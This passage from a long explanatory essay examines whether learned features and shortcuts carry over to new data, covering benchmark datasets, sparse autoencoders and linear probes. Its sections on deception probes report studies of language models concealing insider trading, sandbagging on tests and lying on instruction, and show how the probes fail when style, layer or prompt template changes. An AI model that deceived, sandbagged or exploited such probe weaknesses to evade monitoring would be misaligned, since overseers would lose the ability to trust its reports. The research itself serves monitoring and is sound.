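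Datasets that do challenge shortcuts are often artificial. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) contrasts the subtle shifts in DomainBed with three datasets where a simple shortcut changes sharply. Waterbirds pairs birds with land or water backgrounds, CelebA has photographs of celebrities, and ColoredMNIST has handwritten digits in colours that partly predict their labels. For natural data, Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for events that broke an old correlation, such as a pandemic.

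In the usual version of ColoredMNIST, colour agrees strongly with the label in two settings and disagrees strongly in a third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods do well in the first two and poorly in the third. Adding a setting where colour agreed with the label left the worst result far below the median. Adding one where it disagreed brought the two much closer, so the gap depended on the direction of the shortcut in the extra setting rather than on the number of settings.

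Even a suitable test may reveal little if the model had enough training data. On one version of ColoredMNIST in the 2026 paper, ordinary training on 500 pictures gave 69% accuracy on the new data, 13 points below a reference model that worked with grey digits. With 2,000 pictures, the gap was 3 points.

Tests of language models can have the same weakness. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik et al., 2025) examined whether results on OOD datasets reveal how much models that answer questions about a text rely on documented shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase because it stands near words from the question. The datasets varied greatly in how well they revealed this, and some were worse guides than a simple ID test. This was partly because the same shortcuts worked in both the training data and the supposedly different test data.

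A misspecified test doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut. If the training data contain no harmful shortcut, good models should do well everywhere, and researchers would expect to see accuracy on the line. But that pattern alone can't show whether a shortcut is harmless or the test just didn't check for it.

### Which models go into the comparison

The choice of models can hide a failure just as the choice of examples can, so Teney and colleagues warned against testing only the models with the best in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Suppose a team keeps every model with ID accuracy above 90%. It will discard model A, at 79%, and keep B, at 92%. If the shortcut later reverses for 60% of cases, A would have been right 68% of the time and B only 62%, but the team has no results for A and can't know that it dropped the better model. Teney and colleagues conclude that good performance on new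 data sometimes requires accepting lower accuracy on familiar data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make the related point that a training method for new settings is incomplete until its designers say how to choose among the models it produces.

Including bad models can be misleading too. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained models on Californian census data to predict whether a working adult earns more than $50,000, and tested them on four other states and Puerto Rico. For each of 934 combinations of model type and training options, they trained one model on the original table and others on text embeddings. To make the embeddings, they turned each row into a sentence and used a language model to convert it into 4,096 numbers.

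Many of the models trained on embeddings collapsed, giving everyone the same answer. Of the 96 small neural networks trained on embeddings from one of the four language models, 34 did this in both California and Puerto Rico. A collapsed model's accuracy is the share of people for whom its one answer is right, so models that collapse to the same answer fall on the same point in a plot of in-distribution against out-of-distribution accuracy. In Puerto Rico, where most people in the data earned less than $50,000, these useless models appeared to be among the most accurate.

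When many models fall on a single point, a line can seem to fit the results even if the other models show no linear trend. For example, if 60 collapsed models all score 60% at home and 85% in the new place, and 40 working models average 80% and 70%, with each accuracy varying independently by about 2 points, then R², the measure of fit to a line, is near zero for the working models. It is about 0.96 for all 100 because the line mostly joins two clumps. In the census study, too, R² was much higher for the embedding models than for those trained on the table, even though the embedding models that hadn't collapsed were far from forming a line. Mattioli and colleagues also plotted F1 scores, which made the collapsed models look less successful but didn't remove the misleading correlation.

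*ODP-Bench* (2025) tests methods that try to predict a model's accuracy on unlabelled data, which would help people detect hidden failures before collecting labels. It finds that these methods fail when the data contain groups defined by a strong shortcut. Grouping alone didn't cause the failure, because when the researchers divided the PACS pictures by the kind of object, five of the methods ranked models reasonably well within each group, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

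### The case for natural test sets

There is still a good argument for trusting ordinary test sets. Researchers can make almost any feature fail by constructing a test for that purpose, and digits with reversed colours are poor evidence about hospitals. Data from real hospitals, cameras and websites contain shifts that people have actually encountered. If future settings have the same mix of cases, a user who chooses model B will get 45 more correct answers per 1,000 than one who chooses A. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that their results could also be read to mean that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds in aggregate, a view they associate with Wenzel and colleagues. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* describes a similar usage, in which a shortcut that works in every test set would often not count as spurious.

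Salaudeen and colleagues reply with the example of occupation and gender. If the two are associated throughout society, they will be associated in the training data and in any natural test data. A recommendation system that relies on the association will score well, while people who don't fit the association will keep getting worse recommendations.

The argument for natural test sets is sound when the next setting has the same mix of cases and all mistakes are equally serious, but either condition can fail. Model B makes fewer mistakes than A overall, but among the 300 cases where the shortcut reverses it makes 180 to A's 120, and in a hospital those cases could always be the same kind of patient. The mix can also differ from the one that matters even when all the data are real. Archived X-rays of collapsed lungs include many patients who already have a chest tube, while a hospital would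 want the detector for those who don't. With separate results for patients with and without a tube, the hospital could reweight them to match its own patients, and it can count how many have tubes without waiting for diagnoses.

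## How well do features found inside language models carry over to new data?

Zech and colleagues had to infer from the pneumonia detector's mistakes which features it relied on. Researchers who study language models often start by finding a feature inside the model. They name it something like "deception" and measure it whenever the model processes new text.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of activations for every token, usually thousands of numbers long. Researchers have two common ways of finding named features in these vectors.

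### How a feature gets its name

The older way is to train a linear probe. To find a direction for deception, researchers collect honest and deceptive answers, run the model on them, and save the activations h from one layer. They then fit a logistic regression,

P(deceptive | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where the list of weights w is the direction and b sets the threshold. The name comes from the labels on the training texts. If every deceptive answer followed a long instruction and every honest one a short instruction, "long instruction" would fit the direction just as well.

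The other way is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For an activation vector x, a standard SAE computes

a = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Da + c,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, each entry of a is the activation of one feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of a).

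The first term penalises bad reconstructions and the second keeps most features at zero. The dictionary can contain a million features.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without a list of concepts to find, so researchers have to name its features afterwards. They collect the texts on which a feature is most active and ask a language model to describe what those texts have in common. To check the description, they test whether another language model can use it to predict where the feature will be active in other text.

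Naming a feature assumes that it will mean the same thing on new text. But the observed cases also fit other names, just as the emeralds examined so far fit both "green" and "grue" (green if first examined before some future date, and blue otherwise).

### Truth and the word "not"

Early probes for truth often failed after a very small change of wording. In 2022 and 2023, several teams trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, with some success on topics absent from the training data. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested such probes on negated sentences. Probes trained on affirmative statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France", often did no better than chance on statements containing "not", and sometimes did worse.

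Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2024 that involves two directions. In a simplified version, let t be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activation has size αt along one direction and βtp along a second, perpendicular one. In plain sentences p is always 1, so both directions track truth equally consistently, and a probe trained only on plain sentences will use both. Its score for a new sentence is then

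t × (α² + β²p).

With α = 1 and β = 1.2, true plain sentences score 2.44 and false ones −2.44. But true negated sentences score −0.44 and false ones 0.44, so the probe gets every negated sentence wrong. Training on both kinds of sentence removes the problem, because only the first direction predicts truth in both.

### Deception probes in new scenarios

Tests of deception probes involve larger changes in the data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. In two of them, the model acts as a trader who may conceal insider trading, either in a report or when later asked to confirm what happened. The third covers sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. All the activations came from layer 15 of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

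The role-play probe's AUC was 0.874 on the trading confirmations, 0.706 on the trading reports and 0.606 on sandbagging. The activations contained enough information to do better, since probes trained on labelled answers from each new dataset scored between 0.869 and 0.950, even when limited to 100 directions. The direction the role-play probe learned separated its own training texts but worked less well on other data.

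Those 100 directions were principal components, the directions along which the role-play activations varied most. Yoo and Skapars asked whether a probe trained on fewer of them would carry over better. They first selected components one at a time, each time adding the one that most improved the AUC on labelled examples from the new dataset. They still trained the probe's weights only on the role-play data, and they scored the probe on examples that they had not used to select components. On average, between 8 and 15 components were enough to come close to the performance of a probe trained on the new dataset.

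A team facing unlabelled data can't run that search, so they tried a second method that used only role-play texts. A language model read the eight texts at each end of every component, described the contrast between them, and rated from 1 to 10 how well that contrast should generalise. No component scored above 6. They kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs:

| Components available to the role-play probe | Trading reports | Sandbagging |
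|---|---|---|
| No selection (full activations) | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The descriptions closed 78% of the gap between the first and last rows for the trading reports and 25% for sandbagging. The sandbagging detector is still weak, ranking a deceptive answer above an honest one only about two times in three. The confirmations provide little evidence about the method, because most ways of choosing components did about equally well in those cases.

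The components with the largest weights in the role-play probe carried over no better than the full activations. Strong performance on the training scenarios was therefore a poor guide to which components would be useful elsewhere. A description of what a component responded to was a better guide. However, these results come from one model and one training dataset, and Yoo and Skapars did not switch components off inside the model to check that they carry the contrasts described.

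### Pirates, poets and robots

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes on answers written in different styles. He trained the probes on Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google with 1 to 27 billion weights. The models answered factual questions under standing instructions either to be honest or to give false answers. Every probe had an AUC of at least 0.998 on held-out answers in the same neutral style as the training answers.

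Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles, including pirate, poet and robot. The probes' average AUC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-weight model and to 0.485, about chance, for the largest model. He suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the surface cues the probes had learned.

Next he added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The new probe for the largest model averaged 0.983 on the styles it hadn't seen. Setting this beside 0.485 makes varied training data look like a complete cure, but the two figures come from different layers, 34 and 27. The fair comparison is between probes at the same layer:

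| Style absent from all training | 4B, neutral data only | 4B, varied data | 27B, neutral data only | 27B, varied data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.881 | 0.993 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.804 | 0.937 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Average | 0.916 | 0.979 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Training on varied data raised the largest model's average by 0.062, a real gain, especially for sarcasm, but the probe trained only on neutral answers already scored 0.921 at layer 34. Kumar concludes that the largest model's weakness came entirely from narrow training data. The table is at least as much evidence that the choice of layer was responsible, since at layer 34 the largest model's neutral probe did as well as the smaller model's. Probes at layers 27 and 34 performed almost identically on neutral text, so those results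 could not have predicted how differently the probes would perform on pirate-style text.

The name "deception" is also doubtful. In 29% to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer despite being told to lie. The largest model's probe scored 1.000 on the cases where the model answered falsely and 0.998 on those where it didn't. The probe had evidently learned to detect something about being instructed to deceive, which could still be useful for monitoring a model but doesn't indicate that the answer is false.

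Changing the kind of deception lowered the probes' scores more than changing the style did. Kumar also built a role-play dataset and one from MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's statements with its separately estimated beliefs. In the 4-billion-weight model, the role-play probe scored 0.874 on the factual questions and 0.854 on MASK. In the largest model, it scored 0.774 on the factual questions and 0.222 on MASK, and the factual-question probe scored 0.147 on MASK. In both of these MASK results for the largest model, the direction's relation to the label had reversed. Kumar reports that retraining the probes at the layer best suited to the new dataset didn't help on average. That check is hard to interpret because the average before retraining is 0.602 for the largest model, while the six scores in the main results average 0.418.

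### A perfect score and a shared template

A probe can look much more general than it is when only the topic changes between training and test data. The probe in *Rift* transferred perfectly between geography, science and history, with 12 facts in each subject. But every lie followed a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A program that searched the prompts for "fiction game" would also have scored 1.000 in all six transfers. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

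A later experiment in the same preprint varied the template by adding a bluffing game, in which the model had to make the user believe something false. It also compared three families of models. Their activations have different dimensions, so the author described each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 fixed prompts. Probes trained on one family and tested on another had an average AUC of 0.933 when both training and testing used the fiction template, and 0.821 when the template changed as well. Changing the template within a single family gave an AUC of 0.873.

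These scores are well above chance, so the probes had learned more than the wording of one game. But the later probes also used a different description of the activations, so the drop from 1.000 to 0.873 doesn't measure how much the template contributed. Comparing 0.933 with 0.821 is closer to fair.

The probes might also have relied on length, because the prompts for lies were longer. The author padded the honest prompts with filler until the lengths matched. The AUC for transfer between the Qwen and SmolLM2 families stayed between 0.87 and 0.90, but the AUC of a probe trained on Qwen and tested on Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The filler changed Phi-3's activations unusually strongly, so it is unclear whether the probe had relied on length or the padding made the test invalid. In another test with matched lengths, a probe trained on English lies scored 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish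 and German. Length is an unlikely explanation for that result, though all those lies were about capital cities.

### Do SAE features carry over better?

Many researchers hoped SAE features would be less prone to these failures. A probe that uses a few meaningful features has fewer ways to rely on shortcuts than one that weighs thousands of numbers. The theorem of Aaronson and colleagues similarly favours rules that depend on few features.

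Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) features on 113 binary classification tasks with the model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they trained a probe on only the SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared it with a probe trained on the raw activations. With plenty of ordinary data, adding SAE probes to the methods a researcher could choose from slightly lowered performance on average.

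Eight of the tasks also had test data of a new kind. Three sets used another language, three altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two were harder versions of tests of grammar and logical implication. Each set had 300 examples. The SAE probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the raw activations, although both methods were trained on the same texts.

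To find out why, Kantamneni and colleagues looked at the names of the features in three of the failing probes. The eight features in a probe for the phrase "living room" included one named for mentions of living rooms and another named for objects and materials in scientific experiments. The researchers had a language model rank the features by relevance, then tried keeping only the top-ranked ones. Using one feature instead of eight raised the AUC by 0.024 on this task and 0.052 on another, so irrelevant features explain some of the failure. They concluded that the third task needed all eight.

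In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a similar result on a more practical task, using probes that detect whether a user's request has a harmful purpose. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, which included new wordings of both harmful and harmless requests. Some harmful requests came inside role-play instructions that the training data lacked. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something like a list of synonyms.

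Probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect even on the new prompts. No single SAE feature could fit the training data, but about 20 together could. Those features also passed an in-distribution test but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on new prompts, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some relevant information.

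SAE features did help in one way, by revealing that harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before comparing the methods. This helped the ordinary probes, so the comparison may slightly overstate their performance. Smith and colleagues think they could have found the differences without an SAE, given more time. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, simpler methods had found similar faults in data. Its research team later wrote, in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the team found a strong enough method for comparison.

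### Pictures give a mixed answer

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, report that SAE features improve results on new kinds of pictures. They trained SAEs on the representations of several image encoders. They then trained one linear classifier on the original representation and another on the SAE features, both with ImageNet labels, and tested them on four shifted collections:

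| Test pictures | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with SAE | CLIP | CLIP with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 83.2% | 83.8% | 79.7% | 81.9% |
| New photographs | 75.0% | 75.5% | 70.2% | 72.5% |
| Sketches | 62.2% | 63.4% | 53.5% | 53.8% |
| Photographs chosen to be hard | 58.2% | 61.8% | 42.1% | 39.6% |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.2% | 66.3% | 57.5% | 55.8% |
| Average of the four shifted sets | 67.6% | 66.7% | 55.8% | 55.4% |

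The SAE helped DINOv2 on three of the four collections, but the loss on artistic pictures was larger than the three gains combined. CLIP improved on two collections and did worse on two. A ResNet did worse with an SAE on every collection, which the researchers attributed to its being trained only on ImageNet. The paper's general claim that SAEs improve results out of distribution therefore holds for some combinations of encoder and collection, but not on average.

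These findings don't contradict the ones from language models, because the experiments tested different things. The image classifiers could use all of the SAE's features, eight times as many numbers as the original representation, whereas the language probes used a small selection, which makes the features' names useful to a person checking them.

### When a feature stays silent

A probe can fail on new text even if every named feature it uses looks right in the examples. Suppose a feature is active on 400 of 1,000 harmful requests and on nothing else. Someone who looks only at texts that activate it will name it "harmful requests" without seeing the 600 it missed. A track record compiled from those texts would also omit the 600.

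In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often features activate on new texts similar to those that activated them before. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 examples that activated it and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. They left out the feature's name because a misleading name could have produced the wrong texts. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

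They applied this to an SAE with a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well, but of 1,347 features whose descriptions predicted their activity very well, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. The new texts seem to have been suitable. Human judges, who didn't know which texts were which, rated 79% of the ones that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

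Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. These figures probably overstate the average across all features. Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that needed more context than a short snippet, which removed 79% of the features in the largest SAEs. The new texts also closely imitated the old ones, so they were an easier test than a new language or topic would be.

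Feature absorption is one known reason a feature may fail to activate on text that fits its label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may have a feature for mathematics and a more specific one for algebra. Activating both on a text about algebra incurs a larger sparsity penalty than activating one, so the SAE can learn to leave the mathematics feature at zero. This exception won't appear among the examples that activate the mathematics feature most strongly.

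Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, tried to reduce absorption by replacing 30% of the tokens in the training text with an ellipsis, which breaks up words that usually appear together. On the eight shifted datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, the average AUC rose by 1.48% for the small model Pythia-160M and by 2.4% for Gemma-2-2B. The SAE probes still did worse than probes on the raw activations. Because the models and SAEs differed from those in the earlier study, only the results with and without masking can be fairly compared.

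### When a feature covers too much

A feature can also be active on texts that its name doesn't describe. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain why good results on familiar data don't rule this out. They treat a concept as a set of inputs and compare it with the set of inputs on which a feature, or a group of features together, is active. The error is the probability that an input belongs to one set but not the other. This error may be zero on the available data but large over the wider space of possible activations.

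A ReLU feature is likely to activate on some unrelated kinds of new data because it is active wherever w·x + b is above zero, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, however far away. Suppose the words for animals score between 2 and 3 along some direction and all other words seen so far score below 0. A boundary at 1 separates the two groups, but any new kind of word that scores 50 will also activate the feature. Requiring several features to be active at once can enclose a smaller region.

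One study examined 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, using 168,964 tokens and their first letters. For each letter, it took the narrowest feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. The feature matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The one for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and seemed to respond to a "b" near the start of a token. A rule describing it scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. F1 tends to fall when positive cases are rarer, so a different mix of tokens may explain some of this gap. Still, the extra cases were ordinary tokens that were missing from a sample.

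A track record for an SAE feature may not carry over when the SAE is retrained, because the new SAE may have no such feature. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed, and counted how many features in one had a close match in the other. For SAEs trained on a standard collection of text, about 54% of features matched in the small model GPT-2, but only 11% in Llama 3.1 8B. SAEs trained on text that the model itself had generated had more matches than those trained on instructions, but usually no more than those trained on ordinary web text. The training runs were short, so SAEs trained for longer might match more often.

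### What the tests need to vary

Topic is the easiest thing to change when testing an internal feature, but *Rift* shows that changing the topic alone proves little. The test must also vary the wording, including negation and style, and the format of the prompt, including its length. Every version must include both honest and deceptive answers. If all the honest answers follow direct questions, testing on a hundred more topics will still support "deception" and "fiction game" equally well as interpretations of the feature.

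Researchers also need to test changes in combination. Three topics, three styles and three formats give 27 combinations, and researchers can train a probe on one and test it on others that differ in one, two or all three respects. Tests of single changes would show which one causes a failure, but a probe that handles each change alone may still fail when they are combined. If researchers use these results to choose among many probes or SAE features, they need to run further tests on the one they choose.

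The cause of the behaviour is the hardest thing to vary. Kumar planned a sandbagging dataset but dropped it because the models rarely complied with instructions to do badly. In *Rift*, one of the Qwen models gave in to social pressure on only 1 of 27 questions it could answer correctly when the prompt didn't also give it permission to play a role. As a result, most of the lies in these two studies are ones researchers asked for. A monitor would need to catch lies that nobody requested, and deception probes have hardly any record on those yet.

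## What else should be checked before relying on the record?

Most learned features have a gap in their record, as deception probes do with unrequested lies. Before relying on such a feature in a new setting, people can test it harder with the labelled data they already have. They can also collect unlabelled inputs from the new setting and look for signs that the old results won't apply.

### Keeping only what stays the same

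A track record usually lists how often a feature was right in each setting. The same data can also show whether the feature's relation to the label stayed the same. In 2016, the statisticians Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned this check into a method called invariant causal prediction. Researchers go through every set S of features and test whether, for all pairs of settings e and f,

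pₑ(y | x_S) = p_f(y | x_S).

The features in S must predict the label in the same way everywhere. The researchers keep only the features that appear in every set that passes.

The surviving features are probably causes of the label. A new scanner or a different mix of patients can change the data in many ways, but it changes the relation between an effect and its direct causes only if it acts on the effect itself. The full set of direct causes should therefore pass. If the test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, this set passes at least 95% of the time, and whenever it passes, every feature on the final list is a direct cause. The argument assumes that the researchers measured all the direct causes. With only one setting, every set passes, including the empty one, so the method returns no features.

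In the earlier table of cows and camels, the core feature agreed with the label on 80% of pictures in every setting, while the shortcut agreed on 92% to 95% in the first five. With 300 pictures per setting, a standard test would miss the shortcut's variation about seven times in ten. With 10,000 per setting, it would almost certainly detect it. Extra pictures from the same settings don't improve the zero-failure bound, but they help detect small changes in a relation, which may be signs of larger ones.

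The warning can be false, because core features also vary a little between hospitals, and with enough data a strict test will reject every feature. Passing the test doesn't guarantee reliability either, since a relation that was the same in five settings can still change in a sixth.

### Building invariance into training

Thirty features already form more than a billion sets, and a neural network's features don't exist until training creates them. Martin Arjovsky, Léon Bottou, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz therefore proposed invariant risk minimization in 2019, which makes invariance part of the training objective. Let Φ be the representation, w the final layer, and Rₑ the average error in setting e. The objective is to

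minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w being the best final layer for Φ in every setting e.

Grass fails this condition if the training data include both a pasture and the zoo described earlier, because its best weight is positive in one and negative in the other.

The condition is hard to enforce, since checking it means training a separate final layer for each setting. In practice, the researchers let Φ output the prediction itself, multiply it by a single number w, and minimise

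Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ].

If the slope is zero, scaling the predictions slightly up or down wouldn't reduce the error in that setting. The number λ sets how heavily the objective penalises a nonzero slope.

The cows and camels example shows how weak this penalty can be. Suppose a model may use either the core feature or the shortcut, each with values of +1 and −1, and Rₑ is the average squared error. A feature that agrees with the label in a share p of pictures has a best weight of 2p − 1, which is 0.60 for the core feature in all five settings and between 0.84 and 0.90 for the shortcut. The shortcut's total error is 1.16, compared with 3.20 for the core feature, and its penalty is only about 0.0083λ. The shortcut therefore scores better on the objective unless λ is above about 240. In the sixth setting, the shortcut's best weight is −0.80. Including this one very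 different setting in the training data helps more here than the special objective does, because the core feature then has a slightly lower total error even when λ is zero.

Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski showed in 2020 that, in their linear model, the method can fail unless there are more settings than shortcut features. In an invented example, the style of the X-ray marker at hospital A points towards the right diagnosis by 0.9 units on average, and the patient's position by 0.6. At hospital B, the figures are 0.6 and 0.9. Neither relation is stable, but the sum of the two features points the right way by 1.5 units at both hospitals. If the features have independent noise of the same size, the sum passes as invariant, although both signals could vanish at hospital C. X-rays contain many possible shortcuts, and few teams have data from more hospitals than there are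 shortcuts. The three researchers also found that a nonlinear model can come very close to meeting the method's condition in training and still behave like an ordinary model on data that differ enough from the training data.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz later ran the DomainBed comparison, where careful ordinary training matched invariant risk minimization and the other special methods. Five years later, *ODP-Bench* still reported that no such method had shown a significant improvement over ordinary training, though it cited studies from 2020 and 2022 and didn't run a new comparison. DomainBed's result doesn't show that invariance is useless, since many of its test sets hardly penalise shortcuts, but it leaves little reason to trust a model more because its designers trained it for invariance. Checking the relation in each setting is useful regardless of how they trained it.

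### Changing one thing at a time

Settings usually differ in many ways at once, so a record across them rarely isolates one feature. An intervention does, by changing only that feature and checking whether the prediction changes as it should. Suppose researchers cut animals out of photographs and paste them onto new backgrounds. These are invented results for two models that score equally well on ordinary photographs:

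| Change to the picture | What the answer should do | Model A: answer changes | Model B: answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow replaced by camel, same background | Change | 85% | 12% |
| Grass replaced by sand, same animal | Stay the same | 6% | 81% |

Model B relies on the background. The researchers didn't need a new setting to show this, and they didn't have to label anything because they knew which animal they had pasted.

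The check should also cover whether changing an input moves the prediction in the expected direction. In the pneumonia model by Caruana and colleagues, adding asthma to a patient's record would lower the predicted risk, even though doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Someone who saw this would ask why, and would discover that asthma patients had received intensive care, which lowered their risk.

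Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, measured the effect of such changes on a whole representation. Ordinary collections don't record how two photographs differ, and if every husky in them stands on snow, nobody can separate the dog from the background. The researchers therefore built their own pictures by pasting 61 photographed objects onto 867 nature scenes and applying 18 kinds of change, such as rotation, blur and a shift in colour. Their measure is

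sensitivity = (average distance between the representations of two pictures that differ only in the change) / (average distance between those of any two pictures).

A sensitivity of 0 means the change does not affect the representation. A sensitivity of 1 means the change, such as rotating an object, moves the representation as far as switching to another picture chosen at random.

Speicher and colleagues then trained pairs of models on the same 30 objects. One model's training pictures varied in the same three ways as the pictures in a later task, and the other's varied in three different ways. For the later task, each model kept its representation frozen and was given a new final layer to recognise 30 new objects. Invariance to the right changes mattered as much as the number of training pictures, the design of the network or the choice of training objects, and often more. Invariance to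 the wrong changes could do harm, just as a representation that discards colour is no use for sorting ripe tomatoes from green ones. The researchers mostly used artificial pictures, but they report similar trends on real ones.

A hospital could use the same idea by listing what will differ at its site, such as contrast or patient position, and measuring how sensitive the representation is to each. But people can only change features they have thought of. An edited picture may also be unlike any real one, so the editing itself could cause a wrong answer. DeGrave and colleagues checked for this by also swapping random patches of the X-rays, which had much less effect than swapping the markers.

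### Does the feature reappear?

Triangulation helps with features that nobody can name or edit. Buckner takes the idea from sociology, where researchers have many survey methods but can't fully trust any of them. When several very different methods give the same answer, sociologists take it to reflect a real pattern. Buckner suggests applying many machine-learning methods to the same data. A feature that reliably appears under different architectures and training settings is less likely to be an artefact (a pattern produced by the method itself). He acknowledges that until researchers know which design choices produce which features, they won't know what to vary.

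A more serious objection is that models trained on the same data can all learn the same shortcut. Almost any network trained on Zech and colleagues' X-rays could learn to recognise the hospital, because the images contain that information. Suppose a core feature reappears under a new method 90% of the time, a shortcut in the data also 90% of the time, and an artefact of one architecture 20% of the time. Three reappearances multiply the odds of "core feature" against "artefact" by 4.5³, or about 91, but leave the odds of "core feature" against "shortcut" unchanged.

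Triangulation should use different data as well as different methods. If networks trained separately on X-rays from different countries all learn a similar feature, a local marker style can't explain it, but chest tubes still could, because they can appear in X-rays from any of those countries.

A feature's failure to reappear in other networks is weak evidence against it. Keeping only the features that appeared in all ten of Zhang and Bottou's networks would have discarded many that were useful on another task.

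### Estimating accuracy from confidence

All of these checks concern the feature or the data behind its record. A hospital also wants to know whether the record applies to its own patients, and it usually has plenty of X-rays before it has any diagnoses for them. Saurabh Garg and colleagues proposed a simple way to use unlabelled data in 2022, called average thresholded confidence (ATC). It relies on the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen answer:

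1. Run the model on labelled cases from the original setting that it wasn't trained on. Suppose it gets 100 of 1,000 wrong.
2. Find the threshold that puts the same number of cases below it. If the 100 least confident answers all have a confidence under 0.72, the threshold is 0.72.
3. Run the model on the unlabelled cases from the new setting and count the answers above the threshold. If 7,500 of 10,000 are above it, the predicted accuracy is 75%.

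The method requires only that the number of low-confidence answers match the number of wrong answers in both the old and new settings. If 100 answers are wrong, they don't have to be the 100 least confident ones.

The share of answers above the confidence threshold may not match accuracy on the new data. Suppose a new scanner produces sharper contrast, which makes the model more confident about everything. The share of answers above the 0.72 threshold, which ATC uses as its accuracy estimate, might rise from 90% to 95% while actual accuracy falls to 70%.

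### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Christina Baek and colleagues' method uses a group of models instead of one model's confidence. It rests on their finding, mentioned earlier, that agreement between models often follows the same line as accuracy:

1. Train several models on the same data. For each pair, measure how often the two agree on held-out cases and on the new, unlabelled ones.
2. Rescale these rates with the probit transform and fit a line. Suppose pairs that agree on 84.1%, 93.3% and 97.7% of the old cases agree on 69.1%, 81.6% and 90.3% of the new ones. The rescaled values go from 1, 1.5 and 2 to 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3, so the line has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.3.
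3. Put a model's accuracy on the old cases into the same formula. An accuracy of 95% rescales to 1.645, and 0.8 × 1.645 − 0.3 is about 1.02, which converts back to about 84.5%.

When two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 20% of cases, their average error rate is at least 10%, with no assumptions needed. Agreement doesn't set an upper limit on their error rate, because two models that share a shortcut may be wrong together.

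### Why every method needs an assumption

Vandenburgh's detector mistakes SARS for Covid. If the two diseases look the same on an X-ray, two hospitals could have indistinguishable X-rays even though 95% of the patients it flags have Covid at one and only 20% do at the other. A method that uses only unlabelled X-rays would have to give the same estimate of that percentage for both hospitals, and the estimate would be wrong by at least 37.5 points at one of them.

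Garg and colleagues proved that working out a model's accuracy without labels is in general as hard as finding the best possible model. Someone who could calculate the accuracy of any rule from unlabelled data could try every rule and keep the most accurate one, and so learn to diagnose a disease without seeing any diagnoses.

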